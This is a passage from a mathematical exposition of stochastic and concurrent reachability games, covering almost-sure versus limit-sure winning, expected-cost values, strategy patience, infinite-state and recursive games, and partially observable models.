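Pr(arrival within *k* rounds) ≥ (*p*/*m*)ᵏ.

The controller can repeat the attempt until it succeeds, which it does with probability one. In the window game, *k* = 1, *p* = 1 and *m* = 2, and the bound equals the exact probability, 1/2.

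### An opponent that has to count

Outside *W*, the opponent again has a single strategy that prevents almost-sure winning against every controller strategy. This strategy can be memoryless in a turn-based game but not in hide-or-run, where the controller can get home with probability one against any memoryless strategy. If the opponent throws with the same positive probability in every round, the controller hides until the opponent has thrown the snowball, then runs. If the opponent never throws, the controller runs at once.

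De Alfaro and colleagues prove that finite memory doesn't help the opponent. The controller can track the opponent's memory, hide whenever a throw is possible, and run whenever it is not. As long as the controller hides and the opponent waits, the memory eventually enters a cycle. If a throw is possible somewhere in the cycle, the opponent eventually throws with probability one. Otherwise, the controller can run safely.

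The opponent's probability of throwing has to stay positive in every round but fall fast enough that the throw may never come. For example, it could be 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so against a controller that only hides, there is at least an even chance that the opponent never throws. In any round when the controller might run, the opponent might also throw. De Alfaro and colleagues use a similar sequence for the general case, in which the opponent mostly makes moves that hold the token in *C* and occasionally picks any move at random.

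### What the limit-sure algorithm adds

To win almost surely, the controller must get out of each set *C* without any risk of reaching a deleted state. To win limit-surely, it can accept a risk, provided that it can make

probability of escape / probability of capture

as large as it likes. Here escape means leaving *C* safely, and capture means moving to a deleted state. In hide-or-run, if the controller runs with probability *e* and the opponent throws, the ratio is (1 − *e*)/*e*, or 99 to 1 for *e* = 1/100. If the opponent waits, there is some chance of escape and no risk of capture.

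An algorithm can check this condition by labelling moves, without calculating any probabilities. At the hiding state it proceeds as follows:

- "Hide" gets label 0, because it carries no risk of capture.
- "Throw" gets label 0, because hiding against it leads to escape.
- "Run" gets label 1, because its only danger is "throw", which already has a label.
- "Wait" gets label 1, because running against it leads to escape.

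Every opponent move now has a label, so the state passes the test. The controller also uses the labels to set its strategy. It plays each move with label *i* > 0 with probability *e*ⁱ and splits the remaining probability among the moves with label 0. If some opponent moves had no label, the opponent could play only those and keep the ratio below a fixed limit. This would happen at the hiding state if the opponent had an endless supply of snowballs and a throw at a hiding controller changed nothing. The opponent would throw in every round, and the controller would never get home.

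Apart from this test, the limit-sure algorithm has the same structure as the almost-sure one. The table summarises de Alfaro and colleagues' results for the three kinds of winning state. It gives running time in terms of the size of the game, which is the number of possible next states summed over all states and pairs of moves.

| | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the states | linear | quadratic | quadratic |
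| Controller's winning strategy | memoryless, deterministic | memoryless, may need randomness | a family of memoryless strategies, may need randomness |
| Opponent's strategy outside the set | memoryless | may have to count rounds | memoryless |
| Bound on the number of rounds | yes | not in general | not in general |
| Bound on the expected number of rounds | yes | yes | not in general |

### Why the cost theorem still holds

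Once the controller commits to the uniform strategy in *W*, its random choices combine with those of chance, and only the opponent still has decisions to make. What remains is a finite one-player problem in which every opponent strategy reaches the target with probability one. As in the turn-based case, the highest expected cost in such a problem is finite. With *c* as the largest cost of a round, adding up blocks of *k* rounds gives

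expected cost ≤ *c* · *k* · (*m*/*p*)ᵏ.

In the window game the bound is 2, which is the exact value.

Outside *W*, the value is infinite for the same reason as in turn-based games. The opponent can also announce a strategy first, using one that counts rounds.

Under the infinite-charge convention, a finite concurrent game with non-negative costs has a finite expected-cost value exactly at the almost-sure winning states, and a reachability value of one no longer guarantees that the expected-cost value is finite.

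### The price of hide-or-run

Let each round of hide-or-run cost 1. A controller that runs with probability *e* > 0 can be hit with probability *e*, which makes the expected cost infinite however small *e* is. A controller that never runs can wait forever, which also has infinite cost.

If the opponent throws with probability *d* in each round, the controller's only reply with a finite expected cost is to hide and wait, for 1/*d* rounds on average. The opponent can therefore force an expected cost of 1,000 by choosing *d* = 1/1,000, and can raise it without limit by choosing a smaller *d*. This also shows that the expected-cost value is infinite, although the reachability value is one.

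For each of these opponent strategies, the controller has a reply with finite cost. The opponent needs the strategy with the falling probabilities to make the cost of every reply infinite.

A finite price for being hit shows how the value grows. Suppose a controller that is hit pays *K* and then gets home after all, so that the hiding state belongs to *W*. If the controller runs with probability *e*, an immediate throw makes the expected cost 1 + *eK*, and endless waiting makes it 1/*e*. The controller does best when the two are equal. Writing *v* for the common value, so that *e* = 1/*v*, gives

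*v*² = *v* + *K*.

The opponent can guarantee the same amount by throwing with probability 1/*v* in each round. Against this strategy, a controller that hides waits *v* rounds on average, and one that runs at once has an expected cost of 1 + *K*/*v*, which also equals *v*.

| Price of being hit, *K* | Value *v* | Probability of running in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618… | 0.618… |
| 90 | 10 | 1/10 |
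| 9,900 | 100 | 1/100 |
| 999,000 | 1,000 | 1/1,000 |

The value grows without bound, roughly like the square root of *K*. In the running example, by contrast, it stayed at 5 for every penalty above 40, because the controller had a move that avoided the penalty. In hide-or-run, a larger penalty only makes the controller run less often, so the game takes more rounds.

The first row also shows that the value can be irrational even if all costs and probabilities are fractions, which cannot happen in turn-based games. For *K* = 1, the value is (1 + √5)/2, the golden ratio.

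### How small the probabilities must be

Everett defined the patience of a memoryless strategy as 1 divided by the smallest positive probability with which it plays any move. The controller can win almost surely from *W* with patience at most *m*, because the uniform strategy plays each surviving move with probability at least 1/*m*. Near-optimal play from limit-sure states can require much higher patience.

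Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, illustrate simultaneous moves with a riddle about Dante in Purgatory. Purgatory has seven terraces, and Dante starts on the first. Each day Lucifer hides a penny, heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which. If he is right, he moves up a terrace, and from the seventh he enters Paradise. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace. If he wrongly guesses tails, he loses his chance of Paradise forever.

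With a single terrace, this is hide-or-run, where guessing tails corresponds to running and guessing heads to hiding. With seven, Dante can still reach Paradise with any probability below one, but he has to take smaller risks on the lower terraces. To succeed with probability at least 3/4, he can guess tails with probability 1/5 on the seventh terrace, 1/17 on the sixth, 1/257 on the fifth and 1/65,537 on the fourth. Each denominator is roughly the square of the one before, and on the first terrace the probability is about 3 · 10⁻³⁹. He has to be most careful there because every wrong guess of heads sends him back, so he may face the same risk a huge number of times.

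Hansen and colleagues prove that with *n* terraces, any strategy that gives Dante a success probability of at least 3/4 must sometimes make some guess with a positive probability of at most (1/12) to the power 2ⁿ⁻².

| Terraces | Dante must use a probability no larger than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1/144 |
| 5 | 1/429,981,696 |
| 7 | about 3 · 10⁻³⁵ |
| 10 | about 10⁻²⁷⁶ |

The number of digits roughly doubles with each terrace, so the patience is doubly exponential in the number of states. The bound also applies if Dante remembers and adapts to all of Lucifer's past choices. With seven terraces, Lucifer can make the expected length of the game at least 2 · 10²⁵ years. Hansen and colleagues suggest that it might be more practical for Dante to toss a fair coin every day, which gets him to Paradise within a week with probability 1/128.

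If each day in Purgatory costs 1, the expected-cost value is infinite on every terrace, because Lucifer can always answer a cautious Dante by sending him back.

Hansen and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the same doubly exponential form for all finite concurrent reachability games without chance moves. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) shows that the best general bound on patience is doubly exponential for both players when chance moves are allowed. Even a game with only one state where play can continue may need patience exponential in the number of moves.

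Numerical methods have the same difficulty. After *t* rounds, value iteration counts only arrivals within *t* moves, and in Purgatory early arrivals are rare. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2018), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, ran strategy iteration on the game with seven terraces. After 100 million rounds, its estimate for the first terrace was 0.248, but the true value is 1. The limit-sure algorithm finds that value quickly because it works only with sets of states and labels.

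There is no such shortcut for values other than one. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* presents the first correct stopping rule for value iteration on these games. Of two earlier published attempts, one could return "upper bounds" below the true value, and the other did not always converge when the game had end components.

### Which player can play optimally

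In a concurrent reachability game, the opponent always has an optimal memoryless strategy, but the controller may only be able to get close to the value. Kiefer and colleagues prove that a single memoryless strategy is optimal from every state where the controller has an optimal strategy.

When every round before arrival has a positive cost, the roles are reversed. *Search for an Immobile Hider on a Stochastic Network* (2019) states a general lemma that in a finite game with non-negative payments that add up over time, the value exists and the player who pays, here the controller, has an optimal memoryless strategy. The lemma does not include an infinite charge for never arriving, but with positive costs the total is infinite in that case anyway.

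The opponent may have no optimal strategy, as a single-round game shows. The entries are the controller's total costs, and "dash" against "throw" leads to a dead end.

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Controller walks | 3 | 2 |
| Controller dashes | 1 | ∞ |

The controller can keep its cost to at most 3 by walking. The opponent can deter the controller from dashing by throwing with a small probability *d*, which makes the expected cost of walking 3 − *d*. The value is therefore 3, but the opponent can only approach it, because if it never throws, the controller can dash at a cost of only 1.

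The dead end causes the trouble. Patek and Bertsekas's theorem gives both players optimal strategies, but it assumes that there are no dead ends. Deleting the dead end and the dash, as in the calculation for turn-based games, still gives the correct value of 3. But the opponent's best strategy in the smaller game, always waiting, is a mistake in the original game.

Moves with zero cost can also leave the controller without an optimal strategy. Suppose that rounds of hide-or-run have zero cost, and that a controller that is hit incurs a cost of 1 and then gets home. Running with probability *e* > 0 in each round keeps the expected cost to at most *e*, so the value is 0. No strategy attains this value. If the controller has a positive probability of running in some round, the opponent can throw in that round and make the expected cost positive. If the controller never runs, the opponent can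 wait forever, and the cost is infinite. This cannot happen in a finite turn-based game with non-negative costs.

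## Does the equivalence hold with infinitely many states, infinitely many moves or hidden information?

One half of the theorem, that the value is infinite outside *W*, holds in every game with non-negative costs and an infinite cost for missing the target. The proof works for any number of states and moves, regardless of what the players can see.

The other half of the equivalence is that the controller can keep the expected cost finite from every state in *W*. This can fail in an infinite game, even one without players.

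### The symmetric random walk

A token starts at the whole number 1. Each step costs 1 and moves the token up or down by 1, with probability 1/2 each. The target is 0.

Let *q* be the probability that the token ever reaches 0. Half the time it gets there on the first step. Otherwise it moves to 2, and must then get from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Each of these trips is like the original one and succeeds with probability *q*. So

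*q* = ½ + ½ · *q*²,

which rearranges to (*q* − 1)² = 0. The token reaches 0 with probability one.

The same reasoning gives an equation for the expected number of steps, *E*:

*E* = 1 + ½ · 2*E* = 1 + *E*.

No finite number satisfies this equation, so *E* is infinite. The starting state belongs to *W*, but its value is infinite.

The next table shows what happens if we stop the walk after a fixed number of steps.

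| Steps allowed | Probability of not arriving in time | Average number of steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | 159 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00080 | 1,595 |

Allowing a hundred times as many steps makes failure only ten times less likely, so the average keeps growing. *Recursive Stochastic Games with Positive Rewards* (Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis, 2019) gives this behaviour, known as null recurrence, as the reason a game with infinitely many states can end with probability one and still have an infinite expected total.

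The proof for the finite case fails at its first step, which finds a number *n* such that the token has at least a fixed positive chance of arriving within *n* steps from every state in *W*. In the random walk, the token needs at least *i* steps to get from *i* to 0, so for any *n*, the chance of arriving within *n* steps is zero from every state above *n*. The smallest branch probability is still 1/2, so the failure comes from the unlimited distance to the target.

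*Recursive games: Uniform value, Tauberian theorem and the Mertens conjecture* (2015) calls strategies with the missing property uniformly terminating. A strategy has this property if, for every ε > 0, there is a single number of steps within which play ends with probability at least 1 − ε, from every starting state and against every opponent strategy. The rank-lowering strategy has this property when *W* is finite.

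A common time limit is sufficient for finite values but not necessary. If each step goes towards 0 with probability 0.6, the token gets closer by 0.2 per step on average, so the expected number of steps to reach 0 from *i* is 5*i*. Every state then has a finite value, but no single number bounds them all.

### When the size of the probabilities matters

| Probability of a step towards 0 | Probability of arrival from *i* | Expected number of steps from *i* |
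|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 5*i* |
| 0.5 | 1 | ∞ |
| 0.4 | (2/3)ⁱ | ∞ |

These three walks have the same branches, but *W* contains every state in the first two and only the target in the third. In a finite game, by contrast, *W* depends only on which branches exist. On the third walk, the deletion algorithm would wrongly put every state in *W*, because every state has some chance of reaching 0 and so none would be deleted.

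In *On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) use a walk of this kind to explain why many proofs for finite games fail for infinite ones. A finite game has finitely many values, so there is a smallest positive one. The values (2/3)ⁱ are all positive but get arbitrarily close to zero.

Limit-sure and almost-sure winning can also differ in an infinite turn-based game, without the simultaneous moves that the gap in hide-or-run depended on. Suppose the controller stands on a ladder with infinitely many rungs. On rung *i* it can climb to the next rung or jump, and a jump reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/2ⁱ and otherwise leads to a dead end. The controller can bring its chance of success as close to one as it likes by climbing high enough before it jumps, so the reachability value is one on every rung. But it has to jump at some point to reach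 the target, and every jump can fail, so the expected-cost value is infinite.

Kiefer and colleagues find *W* by deleting states in rounds, as in a finite game. But each round deletes the states whose reachability value in the remaining game is below one. On the ladder, the first round deletes the dead end and the chance states behind the jumps. This leaves only climbing, so every rung's value drops to zero and the second round deletes the rungs. Some games need further rounds even after infinitely many.

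In the game that remains, every state has value one. The controller starts with a strategy that guarantees a 2/3 chance of reaching the target. Whenever the chance guaranteed by its current strategy drops below 1/3, it switches to a new strategy that again guarantees 2/3. After each switch, the probability of needing another is at most 1/2, so the switching eventually stops with probability one. Kiefer and colleagues show that the controller then reaches the target with probability one.

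From a deleted state, the opponent has a single strategy that prevents almost-sure winning against every controller strategy. So one of the two players always has a winning strategy, even with infinitely many moves at a state. This extends qualitative determinacy from finite games to games with countably many states. Outside *W*, the opponent can therefore make the expected cost infinite even if it announces its strategy first.

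If every state has finitely many moves, the winning player has a memoryless strategy that uses no randomness. In a finite game, a memoryless strategy that wins almost surely has a finite expected cost, but the random walk shows that this can fail with infinitely many states.

### Do the costs still have a value?

The general theorems on the order of commitment cover bounded payoffs, but total costs have no upper limit. *Determinacy in Stochastic Games with Unbounded Payoff Functions* (Brázdil, Kučera and Novotný, 2012) proves that the order makes no difference for total costs either. The paper adds up the costs incurred, which gives the same result as the infinite charge for never arriving if, for example, every move before arrival costs 1.

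They also show that the values are the smallest non-negative solution of the Bellman equations, where infinity counts as a possible value. For the symmetric random walk, the equations are

*x*(*i*) = 1 + ½ · *x*(*i* − 1) + ½ · *x*(*i* + 1), with *x*(0) = 0.

Their finite solutions are *x*(*i*) = *ai* − *i*², for any number *a*. Each is negative when *i* > *a*, so the only non-negative solution is infinite everywhere except at the target.

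If the controller has finitely many moves at each of its states, it has a single memoryless, deterministic strategy that is optimal from every state. The opponent may have no optimal strategy, and when one exists, it may need infinite memory.

### Infinitely many moves

The equivalence can fail even with finitely many states if the opponent has infinitely many moves and the costs have no upper limit. Suppose the opponent names a whole number, and the controller then incurs that cost and moves to the target. The controller wins surely in one step, but the value is infinite because the opponent can name any number.

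Any single number the opponent names gives a finite cost, so the opponent has to randomise to make the expected cost infinite. For example, the opponent can name 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility then adds 1 to the expected cost. Brázdil and colleagues give a similar example to show that a player who wants a high total may need randomness to play optimally.

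*Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the opponent chooses a delay instead of a cost. The opponent sends the token to any of infinitely many states, and the token then moves one step at a time to the target. The controller still wins surely, but the opponent can make the delay longer than any fixed number of steps, so the value is infinite even if each step costs only 1.

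### An opponent that can choose ever smaller probabilities

In the next game, each round costs 1 and ends at the target with probability *q*. The opponent chooses *q*, which must be greater than 0 and at most 1/2.

If the opponent chooses the same *q* every time, the token arrives with probability one after 1/*q* rounds on average. That is 2 rounds for *q* = 1/2 and a million for *q* = one in a million, so the expected cost has no upper limit. This looks like another state in *W* with an infinite value. But the opponent can also choose 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The token then never arrives with probability

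3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.58.

The state is therefore outside *W*, and the equivalence holds after all. The mistake was to consider only memoryless opponents, which are enough to test membership in *W* in finite turn-based games but not here.

Now suppose the opponent must choose a number from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability of surviving *j* rounds is at most 0.9ʲ whatever the opponent does, so the state belongs to *W*. The value is 10, which the opponent achieves by always choosing 0.1.

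The first set of choices has no smallest number, so the opponent can always do a little better. Patek and Bertsekas's theorem excludes such cases by requiring the sets of moves to be compact. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its limits. The probabilities and costs must also vary continuously with the moves. The value can still be infinite when the sets are compact. For example, the range from 0 to 0.5 is compact, but the opponent can choose 0 every time. That strategy is memoryless, so the usual test would detect it.

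If there are finitely many states, costs are bounded and the controller has fixed a memoryless strategy, the only danger that infinitely many moves add is that the opponent can take ever smaller risks. Suppose that, from some state and for every *n*, the opponent can make the probability of avoiding the target for *n* steps as close to one as it likes. Then it can stay among such states while making the risk of leaving them in each round as small as it likes. If it keeps these risks to at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, it avoids the target forever with positive probability. So if the controller's strategy wins almost surely, the chance of reaching the target within some fixed number of steps must have a positive lower bound that holds for every starting state and every strategy of the opponent. The proof for the finite case then works again.

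The problem does not arise in polytopal games, in which a player chooses probabilities within linear limits, because Castro and D'Argenio define them with closed intervals, which include their end points. The corners are then permitted choices, so the equivalence for the finite game with only those choices also holds for the polytopal game.

Castro and D'Argenio's theorem on total rewards assumes that play ends with probability one under every pair of strategies. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states, but they show that the threshold question is still in both NP and coNP.

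### Winning may need unlimited memory

When the opponent has infinitely many moves, the controller may need a very complicated strategy to win almost surely. Kiefer and colleagues (2022) construct a turn-based game in which the controller never has more than two moves and can win almost surely from every state. If its strategy uses only a finite memory and a count of the steps so far, the opponent can push the probability of reaching the target arbitrarily close to zero, even if the controller randomises and keeps its memory secret. With finitely many moves at every state, a memoryless strategy would be enough.

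For probabilities below one, it can even happen that neither player has a winning strategy. Suppose a fair coin decides who names a whole number. If it is the controller and it names *n*, the token arrives with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If it is the opponent and it names *m*, the token arrives with probability 1/2ᵐ. The overall probability is

½ · (1 − 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ᵐ),

and the value is 1/2. The controller cannot guarantee a probability of at least 1/2, because the opponent can reply to any *n* with a larger *m*. The opponent cannot keep the probability below 1/2 either, because the controller can reply to any *m* with an equal or larger *n*. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2010), in *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games*, show that this cannot happen if every state has finitely many moves.

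### Programs that call themselves

An algorithm can only work on an infinite game that has a finite description. Recursive programs, in which a procedure can call itself, are a natural source of such games because the program is finite but the list of unfinished calls can grow without limit. *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games*, by Etessami and Yannakakis, introduced games of this kind, which are unrelated to Everett's recursive games.

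Suppose a procedure takes one step, then returns with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself twice. The number of unfinished calls goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, so it follows a symmetric random walk. The procedure halts with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite.

If the procedure called itself only once, its expected running time would be 2. With three calls, the probability *q* of halting would satisfy *q* = ½ + ½ · *q*³, whose smallest non-negative solution is the irrational number (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The equation for the expected running time *x* is simpler because it adds the times of separate calls rather than multiplying probabilities. With three calls, it is *x* = 1 + ½ · 3*x*. Its only finite solution is −2, which cannot be a running time, so the expected running time is infinite.

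Etessami and colleagues study such games with two players, where every step has a positive cost and procedures do not return different results to their callers. They prove that every value is either rational or infinite, and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies that ignore the list of waiting calls. With only one player, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact value, even when it is infinite. With two players, the threshold question and the question of whether the value is infinite are each in both NP and coNP.

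Deciding whether the value is infinite is at least as hard as solving Condon's games, whereas for a finite game with positive costs it takes only polynomial time. To see the connection, suppose a procedure plays one of Condon's games that always ends with probability one. It calls itself twice if the opponent wins and returns otherwise. If the opponent wins with probability *p* and the game takes *t* steps on average, the expected running time satisfies

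*x* = *t* + 2*p* · *x*,

which has a finite positive solution only if *p* is below 1/2. Deciding whether the running time is infinite therefore reveals whether the opponent can win with probability at least 1/2. The polynomial-time algorithm of 2026 for Condon's games does not by itself solve the recursive problem, because this argument translates only in the other direction.

If a procedure can return different results to its caller, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the best expected total is infinite, even with one player. If steps can have zero cost, changing the order in which waiting calls run can also change the value, even from zero to infinity.

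*W* can be infinite in these games, but it may still have a finite description. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues consider games where procedures return no results and the target is a set of lists of waiting calls. They show that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can read such a list and check whether it belongs to *W*.

### Hidden states

So far, the players have known where the token is. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the only player, called the controller, sees just a signal that several states may share. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) study the lowest expected cost of reaching a target with probability one in this model in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*.

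One of their examples has a loop of two states and a loop of three. From a visible starting state, the token moves at random to the first position of one of the loops, but the controller cannot see which loop. The controller can then wait or try to finish. If it waits, the token moves one position along its loop with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. Trying to finish from the last position of a loop leads to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to the start. Trying from any other position leads to a dead end.

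The controller can keep track of the set of states where the token might be. After each move, it lists all possible next states and crosses out those that do not match the signal. In this example:

- after one wait, the token is in position 2 of either loop, so finishing is unsafe because it might be in the longer loop;
- after two waits, it is in position 1 of the shorter loop or position 3 of the longer one, which is also unsafe;
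- after five waits, it is in the last position of whichever loop it is in, so finishing is safe.

The controller therefore needs five successful waits and then a successful finish. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2⁶, so the controller needs 64 attempts on average. Chatterjee and colleagues add more loops whose lengths are prime numbers, so that the first safe moment comes only after almost as many steps as the product of the lengths.

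| Lengths of the loops | States | Average attempts, position hidden | Average attempts, position visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 8 | 64 | 5.3 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 13 | about 1.1 billion | 7.4 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 20 | about 1.6 · 10⁶³ | 9.7 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 31 | about 10⁶⁹⁵ | 12.1 |

The expected cost grows doubly exponentially with the size of the model, but it is finite in every row. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it never grows faster than this. Their proof uses a strategy that depends only on the set of possible states. A move is allowed if the controller can still win almost surely from every set the move can lead to. The controller chooses uniformly at random among the allowed moves, as in concurrent games, and reaches the target with probability one.

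A model with *n* states has fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ such sets, so combining the current state with the current set still gives a finite system. By the usual block argument, the expected cost is finite and at most exponential in the size of this system, which may itself be exponential in *n*. So the equivalence still holds when states are hidden. The same argument works with an opponent who sees everything, if the controller has a winning strategy with finite memory.

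Finding the lowest expected cost is harder than checking whether it is finite. The best move may depend on how likely each possible state is, and there are infinitely many combinations of these probabilities. For positive whole-number costs, Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the lowest cost as closely as desired. It takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but with rules for stopping early it performed well on many standard examples.

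### Hidden states and negative costs

If whole-number costs can be negative, no algorithm can even approximate the lowest expected cost in every case. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this using probabilistic automata, which read a string of letters and accept it with some probability. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether it accepts some string with probability above 1/2.

In each round of their construction, the controller feeds a string of letters to the machine without seeing its state. The total cost falls by 1 if the machine accepts the string and rises by 1 if it doesn't. The other costs in the round cancel out. The controller can play as many rounds as it likes and then move to the target at a cost of 1.

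If some string has acceptance probability *a* above 1/2, each round has an expected cost of 1 − 2*a*, which is negative. For *a* = 0.51, each round lowers the expected total by 0.02, so more than 5,050 rounds bring it below −100. The controller can play any number of rounds before leaving, so the lowest expected cost is −∞. If no such string exists, no round has a negative expected cost, and the best choice is to leave at once for a cost of 1. Even a rough approximation of the lowest expected cost would therefore be enough to decide whether the machine accepts some string with probability above 1/2, which is undecidable.

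It is undecidable whether the value is above −∞. The controller can reach the target with probability one in both cases. An algorithm can still decide whether the controller can do this by examining the finitely many sets of possible states.
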